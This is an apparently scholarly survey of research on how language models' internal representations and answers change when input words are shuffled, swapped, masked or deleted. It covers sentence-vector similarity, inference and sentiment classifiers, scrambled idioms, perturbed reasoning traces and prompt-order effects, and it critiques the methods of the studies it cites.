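| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.07 | 5 |
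| 2 and 4 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.06 | 4 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35), or 0.77. B's vectors lie in a narrow cone and its distances are all tiny, but this doesn't affect the correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

Wu and Khosla's counterfactual variant leaves A's table as it is. B's new table contains the distances between intact sentences and altered ones:

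$$D^{B,g}_{ij}=d\big(f_B(x_i),\,f_B(g(x_j))\big),\qquad i\neq j$$

Here *x* is an intact sentence, *g* is the alteration and *f*<sub>B</sub> gives B's vector. If the alteration doesn't affect B's vectors, their agreement with A is the same as for intact text. If agreement drops, the altered sentences have different positions relative to the *other* sentences than the originals had.

The condition *i* ≠ *j* excludes the distance between a sentence and its own altered version, because that entry in A's table is zero. The method therefore measures whether the scrambled version of "The cook is serving soup" is still near the sentence about the chef and far from the one about the dog, not how far scrambling moves the sentence.

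### Scrambling against rewording

Wu and Khosla compared 16 models: eight encoders, two versions of GPT-2 and six newer decoders with up to 7 billion parameters. They averaged the token vectors of the next-to-last layer. A language model wrote 750 sentences of 18 to 35 words, each with a paraphrase, and a second model checked that each pair had the same meaning.

| What model B reads | Agreement with A reading intact sentences |
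|---|---|
| Intact sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| The same words in random order | 0.22 |
| Only content words and negations, in random order | 0.21 |

A bag-of-words encoder would show the opposite pattern, with some loss from paraphrase and none from scrambling, apart from the effect of the punctuation Wu and Khosla removed. These models' vectors therefore depend heavily on word order near the output. After scrambling, words like "the" and "of" contribute almost nothing to the agreement.

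The first layer looks like a bag of words. There, scrambled sentences match the other model's intact sentences almost as closely as intact ones do, and more closely than paraphrases do. Within the early layers, paraphrases become the closer match, and the gap widens through the middle of the network. Two other measures, which fit a map from one model's vectors to the other's, gave the same ordering, although scrambling lowered their scores less.

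The drop to 0.22 doesn't mean that half of the meaning is lost. In another experiment, both models read the same altered text, made from 750 sentences written by people. Agreement was 0.38 for word lists, 0.34 for grammatical sentences with made-up content words, and 0.31 for lists of made-up words. The two experiments used different sentences, so the comparison is rough, but part of the drop to 0.21 for word lists probably comes from comparing ordered text with disordered text. The 0.31 is a reason for caution about the whole method, because lists of made-up words have no meaning and the agreement must come from something else, such as length or spelling.

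### Why swapped roles barely register

Wu and Khosla also altered sentences in ways that keep them grammatical. Agreement barely fell when they turned "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president", changed embedded clauses, or reversed the order of two sentences. But changing negation, for example by replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. They conclude that agreement on the role, clause and sentence-order pairs depends largely on shared words.

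That may well be true, but the result for roles is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method leaves out each sentence's distance from its own altered version. If a model represented roles perfectly, its vectors for the two sentences about the doctor would differ, but both should be about equally far from a sentence about a boy kicking a ball. Most of the table would therefore stay the same. The swap would mainly affect distances to sentences with similar participants, though there may be quite a few of these, since some of the role pairs come from HANS, which reuses the same professions. The tiny drop suggests that roles contribute little to these vectors, but it can't show that they are absent.

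By contrast, many unrelated sentences can contain negation. If a model places negated sentences near one another, removing "nobody" changes a sentence's distance from all of them. Word counting would also produce some of this effect, but Wu and Khosla point out that the gap grows through the middle of the network, which suggests that more than the presence of a negative word is involved. The result is also compatible with the very small distances between sentences and their negations in *ANALOGICAL*, because a sentence can stay close to its own negation while its ranking relative to hundreds of other sentences changes.

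The method is also better at detecting broad differences than fine ones. On 10,000 sentences from the web, overall agreement between models was about 0.53. When Wu and Khosla counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbors, agreement fell to about 0.10. So the models roughly agree on which sentences are about similar things but barely agree on the order of close neighbors, where a difference in roles should show up.

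Agreement between models is indirect evidence about either of them. If model B represents roles and model A doesn't, a role swap changes only a part of B's table that never matched A's, so the correlation between the tables does not change. An average over many pairs of models can also hide a model that behaves differently from the rest.

Denning and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an 8-billion-parameter decoder. They made four versions of each of 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and measured how close each version's vector was to the original's. The similarities reflected grammatical form but not whether the roles of doer and recipient were the same or reversed, whereas people's similarity ratings did reflect the roles. They also found little sign of the roles in any subset of the hidden units. However, some attention heads, the parallel units that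 carry out attention within a layer, distinguished the roles reliably whatever the grammatical form. These models can therefore identify who did what to whom, but this information has little influence on the sentence vector.

### Detecting disorder without tracking meaning

A model can react strongly to scrambling and weakly to a role swap because the two changes differ in how unusual they make the text. Scrambling a 25-word sentence gives nearly every word new neighbors and produces sequences that rarely occur in English. A role swap moves two nouns, and the result is as ordinary as the original. A model that tracked only how unlikely a sequence is, without representing roles, would show the same contrast.

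A signal for "disordered text" could lower the counterfactual score by itself. If scrambling shifted every sentence's vector in the same direction, it would bring the scrambled sentences closer to some intact ones and farther from others, regardless of content. Wu and Khosla subtract the average vector before computing distances. This would remove the shift if they did it separately for scrambled text, but they don't say whether they did.

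Two studies of *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe a cloud of points, offer more evidence that models process disordered text differently. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) measures it for the token vectors of a single prompt. The dimension peaks in the early to middle layers, and the peak is higher when the prompt is shuffled more. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) measures it across a collection of inputs and finds a much lower peak for random text and no peak in untrained models. These results needn't conflict, because the two papers measure different clouds of points. Both find a difference between ordered and disordered text, but this doesn't show that a model has understood the ordered text.

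The effect of shuffling a sentence on BERT's token vectors depends on the layer and on the size of the shuffled blocks. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) shuffled sentences in blocks of one to seven words. They then put the token vectors back in the original order, so that each word was compared with itself, and measured how much the vectors had changed. Shuffling single words distorted the vectors even in early layers, while shuffling long blocks left them largely intact until deeper layers. Early layers therefore seem to build on a word's near neighbors, and later layers on wider context. Untrained models did not show this trend.

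Exchanging two whole phrases also distorted the vectors less than exchanging two stretches of the same length that were not phrases. Swapping noun phrases distorted them less than swapping verb phrases. But swapping noun phrases can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "the dog bit the man" becomes "the man bit the dog". Sensitivity to phrase structure therefore does not guarantee sensitivity to who did what to whom.

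Later layers can also partly compensate for scrambled text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) scrambled the letters inside words and trained a classifier on the hidden states of each Llama 2 layer to answer questions about a dialogue. The answers tended to improve with depth when only some of the words were scrambled, but when every word was scrambled, even the 70-billion-parameter model's hidden states were of little use.

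### Why pooling changes the verdict

In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) increased the disorder in steps by cutting texts into blocks of eight, four, two or one words and shuffling the blocks. They then compared the averaged vectors of the shuffled texts with those of the originals.

| Vectors averaged | Blocks of eight words | Single words |
|---|---|---|
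| T5, contextual | 0.906 | 0.729 |
| BERT, contextual | 0.890 | 0.724 |
| T5, input embeddings | About 0.90 | About 0.90 |

T5's input embeddings are fixed vectors, so their averages before and after shuffling should have a cosine of exactly 1. Something other than word order must account for the missing 0.1. The researchers may have cut the texts to a fixed length after shuffling, which would change which words remain. The same cause could also explain most of the initial drop to 0.906 and 0.890 in the contextual vectors. The further fall to about 0.73 is better evidence that the model is sensitive to order, because the input embeddings don't show it.

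Du and Ma also compared the first token's vector instead of the average. For the input embeddings, the cosine similarity fell sharply because a different word now came first. Word order therefore appears to have almost no effect on these embeddings under one pooling rule and a very large effect under the other, even though they contain no information about context. The averaged vectors of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less than those of T5 and BERT, but this difference means little without a baseline for unrelated texts.

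Averaging can also hide changes that the individual tokens do register. If 25 token vectors each move by a distance of 1 in unrelated directions, their average moves by only about 1/√25, or 0.2. If they all move in the same direction, the average moves by the full 1. In a role swap, the changes may cancel completely. Suppose a model marks the one who acts by adding a vector *r* to that noun, and the one acted on by subtracting it:

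$$(\text{dog}+r)+(\text{man}-r)=\text{dog}+\text{man}=(\text{dog}-r)+(\text{man}+r)$$

Each noun's vector encodes its role perfectly, but the sum of the vectors is the same whichever noun does the biting. Wu and Khosla used averaged vectors, so such cancellation could contribute to their result for roles. It is less likely to explain the result of Denning and colleagues, who got similar results with averaged vectors and with a single token's vector.

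Representing a text by its final token alone can bias a comparison toward changes near the end. *SOL* (2026), which measures the distance between collections of texts, shuffled 20% of the tokens within either the first or the last 5% of each text. With a measure that uses tokens throughout the text, GPT-2-large's score rose from 0.224 to 0.340 when the shuffling was near the start, but only to 0.226 when it was near the end, because damage in a decoder affects only the tokens that follow it. With only the final token's vector, the bias reversed, and shuffling near the end had about nine times the effect of shuffling near the start. Dream, a model that reads in both directions, reacted about equally to both with the first measure.

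A vector that changes a lot can still be useful. In *ReverseEOL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 reversed sentences, told it they were reversed, and asked for each one's meaning in one word. The resulting vectors differed much more from the usual ones than vectors from differently worded prompts did. But their match with human similarity ratings fell only from 74.9 to 71.3, and their average score on a wider set of embedding tasks was almost unchanged, at 44.5 against 44.6. Vectors from randomly shuffled sentences did worse by themselves, but averaging them with the original sentences' vectors raised the match from 74.9 to 76.7. This fits with how well word overlap alone predicted the human ratings in SICK.

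### Jumbled sentences in older and newer models

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared older sentence encoders with decoders in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. Starting from 1,200 words, they had a language model write sentences and several kinds of variations on them. The jumbled versions range from one or two swapped words to a complete shuffle. The table gives the average angle in degrees between the embeddings of the original and altered sentences, where 0 means they point in the same direction.

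| Model | Jumbled | Paraphrase | Active to passive | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 19 | 43 | 25 | 38 |
| SimCSE | 15 | 26 | 16 | 27 |
| Llama 2 | 52 | 26 | 28 | 23 |
| Llama 3 | 38 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| OLMo | 35 | 31 | 31 | 25 |
| Mistral | 28 | 26 | 24 | 20 |

The table omits a seventh model, OpenELM, because its published figures for jumbling are identical to those for the passive, probably because of a copying error.

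The two older encoders place a jumbled sentence closer to the original than they place a paraphrase, as a word counter would. The decoders do the reverse, though in Mistral the difference is only two degrees. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 is the best at capturing word order, but the last two columns are less favorable to the decoders. All four shift a sentence's representation farther for the passive than for the negation, although only the negation changes the meaning. Both older encoders shift it farther for the negation. Each column uses different source sentences, so differences of a few degrees mean little, but the split between the two groups is consistent, with the decoders most sensitive to scrambling and grammatical form and the older encoders more sensitive to "not". Training may explain this, since Sentence-BERT learned from pairs labeled as contradictions but had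 no reason to learn that scrambled sentences mean something different.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) avoided pooling by following one word through the 28 layers of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". For comparison, they used words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank" (of a river or for money). They report median cosine distances.

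| Layers | Same word, roles reversed | Same word, unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| Middle | 0.223 | 0.546 |
| Late | 0.190 | 0.482 |

Reversing the roles therefore changes a word's vector by up to about two-fifths as much as changing its meaning does. But part of this change is unavoidable in a decoder. In the first sentence, "cat" comes before the verb, so its vector can't record that the cat is chasing. In the second, it comes after the verb, so its vector can record that the cat was chased. The "bank" comparison also overstates the effect of changing a word's meaning, because the two sentences differ in much more than the meaning of "bank". A fairer test would also include a word used with the *same* meaning in two unrelated sentences.

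The distances also shrink in the late layers, but for the ambiguous words, the remaining difference still determines what the model predicts. Scott and colleagues tested this by taking a word's late-layer vector from one sentence and inserting it into the other. About 95% of the model's ten most likely next words then matched those for the sentence the vector came from. Reversing the roles of the cat and the mouse produced only small distances, but the researchers didn't repeat the test for that case, so it's unclear how much the reversal affects the model's output.

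## Whether a model's answers change when its input is scrambled, cut or masked

A sentence's vector can change without changing what the model goes on to do, so checking the model's answers to a task is a more direct test. If an answer stays the same after the words are shuffled, the model may have ignored their order, or it may have worked out what the original sentence probably was. The task may also not require word order. For example, shuffling "the film's performances are thrilling" leaves the word "thrilling", which is enough to show that the review is positive. This last explanation concerns the task rather than the model, so it can be true together with either of the others. Similarly, when a word is deleted or masked, the model may ignore its absence, guess it or not need it.

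### Questions cut down to one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words one at a time for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They defined the importance of a word as the confidence the model loses without it:

$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Here *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to its original answer *y* for the input *x*, and *x*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the input without word *i*. The search removed one of the least important words at each step and followed several deletion paths at once to find the shortest input that still produced the original answer.

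They tried this on questions about a paragraph, questions about an image, and natural language inference. They shortened the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, image or first sentence intact. On average, the shortened questions had 2.3 words and the shortened second sentences had 1.5. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

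Crowdworkers did much worse with the shortened inputs. Their scores fell from 81 to 32 on the paragraph questions, from 76% to 41% on the image questions, and from 76% to 28% on entailed sentences. The first word removed from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos", although the paragraph also says where the Panthers practiced. The model kept answering "Stanford University". The paragraph uses "practiced" as a verb only for the Broncos, so matching that word may have been enough to find the answer.

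Because this procedure searches for deletions that keep the answer, its results look more dramatic than those of random deletion would. Natural language inference has only three labels, and a ten-word sentence can shrink to any of ten single words. If the model gave each word a random label, at least one would match the original label 98% of the time. The paragraph questions are stronger evidence, because the model had to choose exactly the same stretch of text, which would rarely happen by chance. In the Tesla example, the model apparently defaulted to one answer for the paragraph, whatever the question.

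### Shuffled sentences in 2020 and 2021

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, each with two possible answers. They kept only examples that a classifier got right and balanced the two answers, so accuracy was 100% before shuffling and guessing would give 50%. They then shuffled all the words of one sentence in each example.

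| Task | Words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does one text entail the other? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Are the two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Are the two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is the film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

The 83.2% for duplicate questions overstates the problem. Half of the original answers are "not duplicates", and that answer should stay the same when one question turns into nonsense. A model that rejected every shuffled question would score 50%. The figure does imply that at least two-thirds of the real duplicates kept their label, which is still a lot. Pham and colleagues allow for this with a sensitivity score that runs from 0 for a classifier whose answers never change to 1 for one whose accuracy falls to chance:

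$$s=\frac{100-p}{100-50}$$

where *p* is the accuracy after shuffling. The score is 0.34 for duplicate questions, 0.21 for the passage task and 0.99 for grammar.

The grammar result shows that these networks can register word order. The grammar classifiers started from the same pretrained networks as the others but labeled nearly every shuffled sentence ungrammatical. Further training on film reviews apparently did not require the networks to use that ability.

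Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, compared several ways of damaging the same inputs. When they shuffled the second sentence of each inference example so that no two neighboring words stayed together, RoBERTa kept its original answer 79% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Sorting the words alphabetically gave the same figure. When they removed the half of the tokens that RoBERTa relied on least, it kept its answer 69% of the time. On all five of their datasets, removing these tokens changed more answers than shuffling all the words did. So these models depended more on which words were present than on their order.

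RoBERTa's average confidence on the damaged inference examples was about 95%. Crowdworkers judged 94% of the shuffled sentences incomprehensible. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to reconstruct damaged inputs as best they could and do the task. The crowdworkers were 35% accurate, compared with 77% on intact text. This doesn't show how well people handle shuffled sentences alone, because the damaged inputs also included some that nobody could reconstruct, with only one word left or half their words replaced at random.

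### When a label survives at least one permutation

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 permutations of each pair of sentences in an inference test, leaving no word in its original position. For example, "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants" became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily". RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one permutation for 98.7% of the MNLI examples, higher than its 90.6% accuracy on the intact sentences.

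This measure rises with the number of permutations tried. If each permutation independently has a probability *p* of receiving the correct label, the chance that at least one of *q* permutations does so is

$$1-(1-p)^q$$

A model that picked one of the three labels at random would pick the correct one at least once 33% of the time with one permutation, 87% with five, 98% with ten and almost always with a hundred. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the measure approaches 1 when there are many permutations.

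A model that ignored word order entirely would give all 100 permutations the same label as the original, so its score would equal its ordinary accuracy. RoBERTa scored 98.7%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 90.6%, which is evidence that it is sensitive to order. On about 8% of the examples, it was wrong about the intact sentences but right about at least one scrambled version.

A more informative measure is the share of an example's permutations that receive the correct label, averaged over the examples the model originally got right. The table gives both measures for three imaginary models and two real ones. InferSent is an older recurrent encoder.

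| Model | At least one of 100 permutations correct | Average share of permutations correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores order, 90.6% accurate on intact text | 90.6% | 100% |
| Gives each permutation a random label | Nearly 100% | 33% |
| Calls all scrambled text "neutral" | About 33% | About 33% |
| RoBERTa | 98.7% | 70.7% |
| InferSent | 90.4% | 84.2% |

RoBERTa's 70.7% is a little over halfway between the 33% that random labels would give and the 100% that complete indifference to word order would give. InferSent is closer to a bag-of-words model, which ignores order entirely. Sinha and colleagues also argue that chance can't explain the results, because the models were very confident in their correct labels for scrambled text. The 70.7% is better evidence against chance than this confidence, since a model can be sure of "entailment" for one permutation and equally sure of "contradiction"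 for the next.

The gap between RoBERTa and people is also smaller than it looks. Two experts labeled 200 scrambled examples and got 58% and 38% right, but the researchers had selected only permutations that RoBERTa labeled correctly, so its score on them was necessarily 100%. On the half whose unscrambled originals RoBERTa had also labeled correctly, the experts scored 65% and 41%. RoBERTa averaged 71% over all permutations of examples whose originals it got right, close to the better expert's 65%.

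### Telling the three explanations apart

One way to test whether a task needs word order is to check how well the words alone predict the answer. For film reviews, Pham and colleagues took the examples that a RoBERTa classifier still got right after five different shuffles. They found the most important word in each using LIME, a tool that masks words at random and estimates how much each one contributes to the model's confidence. The review was positive every time a dictionary of opinion words listed that word as positive, and negative 94% of the time when the dictionary listed it as negative. They estimate that a single word is enough to classify at least 60% of the reviews. An unchanged answer after shuffling is therefore weak evidence, on this task, about how a model represents sentences.

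To tell whether a model ignores word order or reconstructs the original sentence, a test needs a reordering that is also fluent but means something different. For example, a model might read "The lawyer saved the author" and have to name the person saved. If it ignores order, it must give the same answer for "The author saved the lawyer", so one of the two answers will be wrong. If it reads order normally but repairs scrambled text, it will get both right. But on a random scramble of the five words, even a model that repairs text can only guess, because both sentences are equally plausible repairs.

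Pham and colleagues came close to this test by swapping two nouns in each question. Their classifiers, which judged whether a passage answered a question, kept 94% of their correct answers after the swap. In one example, a classifier still judged that a passage saying how long Phillips managed Apollo answered the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" A human reader might also assume the nouns had been switched by mistake, since a space program can't manage a person. The HANS examples don't invite this correction because the sentences are plausible with the nouns in either order, and BERT got none of the subject-object swaps right.

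Pham and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in RoBERTa. Of its 144 attention heads, they found 15 that match similar words in the question and the passage, regardless of position. Switching off these 15 reduced accuracy on intact examples from 100% to 76%, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97%. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on word matching even when the question was well formed.

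None of this means that word order has no effect inside a model, since Wu and Khosla found that scrambling disturbed the similarity structure of hidden states far more than paraphrasing did. Small displacements may simply have a small effect. In attention, a token assigns each earlier token a score that determines how much information it takes from it. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, found that this score is close to a sum of two parts:

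$$w(q,k,d)\approx f(q,d)+g(q,k)$$

Here *q* is the current token, *k* is the earlier one and *d* is the distance between them. For a Llama model, this sum had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual scores. If a word moves from three tokens away to five, *f* changes but *g*, the part that depends on content, does not. Moving 5% of the tokens by up to five positions lowered the model's accuracy on questions about research papers only from 42.5% to 42.3%. Moving half of them lowered it to 37.4%. A model that works this way can tolerate slight disorder without ignoring word order or restoring the original order.

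The evidence that models reconstruct the original sentence is less direct. Sinha and colleagues found that RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT more often labeled reordered sentences correctly when words had typical neighbors, such as a noun after an adjective. The older networks did not show this pattern. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the newer models partly rebuild the sentence using which words usually appear next to each other. But a model that uses only short stretches of text would also do better when those stretches look normal, without rebuilding anything.

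It is more plausible that models reconstruct the original text when letters are scrambled than when words are. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) found that GPT-4 could restore text with scrambled letters almost perfectly. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) suggests this is possible because few English words become identical when their inner letters are scrambled, and those that do, such as "form" and "from", usually have such different meanings that the context separates them. The words of a sentence determine their original order less reliably than the letters of a word do, as the example of the lawyer and the author shows.

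### Explaining a scrambled expression without restoring it

The words of a scrambled sentence may fit together in more than one sensible order, which makes it hard to score a model on restoring the original. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this problem with OrderProbe, a test built from 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each expression has only one conventional order, and the researchers removed any whose characters could also form another established expression. They gave twelve models all 23 wrong orders of each expression and asked for the original and a one-line explanation of its meaning.

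Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions, compared with about 4% for guessing. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20% to 62% but lowered Qwen-3-8B from 16% to 13%. The models did worst on Korean, averaging 5.7%, compared with 25.2% for simplified Chinese. A Chinese character usually means something by itself, while a Korean syllable often doesn't, so scrambled Korean syllables give the reader fewer clues to the original expression.

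The models often explained a scrambled expression correctly without restoring its original order. One item was the Chinese expression *qing guo qing cheng*, literally "topple state, topple city", which describes a woman of extraordinary beauty. DeepSeek-V3 gave this meaning when shown the scrambled characters, but Qwen-3-8B wrote about countries and cities falling to an enemy.

The size of the gap is unclear because restoration is scored as all or nothing, while explanations get a similarity score between 0 and 1. The models' average explanation scores, between 0.40 and 0.52, therefore can't be compared with a restoration rate of 31%. The existence of a gap still matters for the three explanations, because a model can recognize an idiom from its four characters in any order, so a correct explanation of scrambled text doesn't show that the model reconstructed the original.

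Models also restored few made-up expressions, at a rate only slightly lower than for real ones. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that remembering idioms explains only part of the performance. They ran the tests between October 2025 and January 2026 on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates probably understate what newer models can do.

### Scrambled reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) altered these traces and gave them back to the model that wrote them, together with the question. They tested OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the benchmarks AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), CodeElo (programming problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four answer options).

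The results depend heavily on how the model gives its answer. In *free generation*, it can write freely after the altered trace. In *forced extraction*, the researchers add a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is", and the model has to complete it immediately. With no trace, DeepSeek solved 46% of the AIME problems in free generation and none under forced extraction. So in free generation, a correct answer after a badly damaged trace may only mean that the model solved the problem again. The researchers therefore used forced extraction for their main results. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of OLMo, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, in that order.

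| Trace | AIME 2025 | CodeElo | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0 / 91.3 / 88.7 | 55.9 / 50.3 / 63.5 | 58.1 / 71.2 / 78.8 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 / 90.9 / 89.7 | 46.3 / 43.4 / 61.0 | 55.6 / 71.2 / 78.8 |
| Words shuffled | 77.7 / 62.2 / 89.7 | 0.3 / 31.1 / 27.2 | 48.0 / 55.6 / 69.7 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 / 3.3 / 16.3 | 12.8 / 27.5 / 20.8 | 26.8 / 44.4 / 56.1 |
| No trace | 0.0 / 4.0 / 0.0 | 7.6 / 21.8 / 0.0 | 35.9 / 44.4 / 47.0 |

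The table shows that shuffling the lines lowers scores on programming problems by 9.6 points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek, and lowers OLMo's score on the science questions by 2.5 points. A version of OLMo without instruction tuning loses 15.3 points on programming. The abstract reports a loss of less than half a percentage point, and the introduction extends this to all three models and all three benchmarks, but the table supports that claim only for mathematics and for two of the three models on science.

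Models still reach between 62% and 90% accuracy on AIME when all the words in the reasoning trace are put in random order. On programming problems, the same shuffling wipes out OLMo's accuracy and cuts DeepSeek's by more than half. On the science questions, a model can often choose the right option without any trace, so the baseline should be its score with no trace. GPT-OSS scores 44.4% with no trace, 55.6% with shuffled words and 71.2% with the intact trace, so shuffling removes nearly three-fifths of the gain from the trace.

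The tasks differ in what the model has to take from the trace. An AIME answer is a single whole number, and the trace usually contains it. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the model finds that two number bases, 21 and 49, satisfy the condition, adds them to get 70, and repeats that answer six more times while checking its work. To finish the phrase "Thus, the answer is", the model only has to find that number. A program is many words long, so a model can't recover one as easily from words that are out of order.

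In the masking experiments, which used GPT-OSS on AIME, replacing every occurrence of the correct answer with a placeholder lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. The model could still answer most questions, perhaps because the trace often leaves only a last step to do, such as adding 21 and 49. Masking all the letters didn't reduce accuracy, which was 96.0%, but masking all the digits reduced it to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that numbers are essential, but AIME answers are numbers, so masking the digits also hides the answer. The drop from 73.3% with only the answer masked to zero with all the digits masked shows that the other numbers matter when the answer is missing, but not that they matter when it is present.

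Combining the alterations shows an effect of line order that single alterations hide. A model can do without the original order mainly when the trace states its answer and labels it. With the question removed and the letters masked, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 54.0%. The correct answer was still in the trace, but without words such as "answer", a number's position near the end is one of the few clues that it is the answer. When the researchers also masked the answer, accuracy fell to 18.8% in the original order and 3.6% after shuffling.

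Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model picks the most frequent candidate answer. They inserted "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. This is evidence against the model simply choosing the most frequent number. They suggest that the model follows the mathematics, but the result is weaker evidence for that, because 123 is seldom related to the problem. Inserting a wrong number from the model's own calculations would be a harder test.

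*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) explains similar results by arguing that small models read the answer off a trace largely by copying a number from the expected position. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-1B kept 82% of its correct answers when the steps in its own traces were shuffled, 77% when the words were shuffled and 15% when the tokens were shuffled. A Qwen model wrote its traces as numbered lists, and when it failed after its steps were shuffled, it usually began another list item instead of answering.

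These results help show how models use their reasoning traces, but they provide little evidence about whether models understand scrambled sentences. If a trace states the answer, a model forced to extract it mostly doesn't need word order. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 300 mathematical traces come from only 30 problems.

### Reordering and shortening prompts

Many studies of prompt order move whole sentences, answer options or examples instead of words. This usually preserves the meaning, so the model's answer should stay the same. If it changes, the model has made what Chen, Ji and Evans call a fickle error.

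*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on five datasets. Swapping the two sentences in a paraphrase question lowered GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.74 to 0.72. Shuffling the passages in a search task lowered it from 0.49 to 0.45. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o stayed at 0.83, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.76 to 0.73.

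Shuffling nearly always lowered scores, which is odd because the original order should have no advantage. Guan and colleagues suspect that the models learned certain patterns or were trained on the test data. Another possibility is that a dataset puts correct answers in some positions more often than others and the model happens to favor those positions. Shuffling would then remove this chance advantage. They report only overall scores, so readers can't tell how many individual answers changed.

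Other work finds that the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), moving the instruction away from the text to be classified lowered five models' accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points on news topics and film reviews. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same move changed accuracy by at most about 6 points in either direction. *Order Matters* (2025) found that reordering the worked examples in a prompt changes results about as much as choosing different examples. Trying 64 to 128 orders on a small development set was enough to find an order close to the best.

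Larger and newer models are also sensitive to order when a prompt contains many items to process together. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) placed items with different labels at fixed positions in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 81.7% accuracy, with a gap of 40 points between the best and worst arrangements. For GPT-5.4 nano, the gap was 70 points. Models generally did best when the items with the most common label came first, and over half of them did worst when those items were in the middle.

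In logical reasoning, newer models handle a change of order well but not a change of wording. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Also rewording them, for instance by turning "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. A model that ignored word order would also have trouble with the rewording, but it couldn't solve these problems at all, because the order of A and B within each statement determines the answer. The nearly unchanged accuracy after reshuffling is therefore what we would expect if a model reads each statement properly and then combines them.

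Researchers also need to choose carefully which words to delete when they shorten prompts. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) deletes whole word classes in stages, so researchers can trace a loss of accuracy to the kind of word removed. The first stage removes words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, the second keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, and the third drops the verbs. "The cook is serving delicious soup to a hungry guest" becomes "cook is serving delicious soup hungry guest", then "cook is serving soup guest", then "cook soup guest". Deleting by word class is more informative than deleting 20% of words at random, but the second stage also deletes "not", because it is an adverb.

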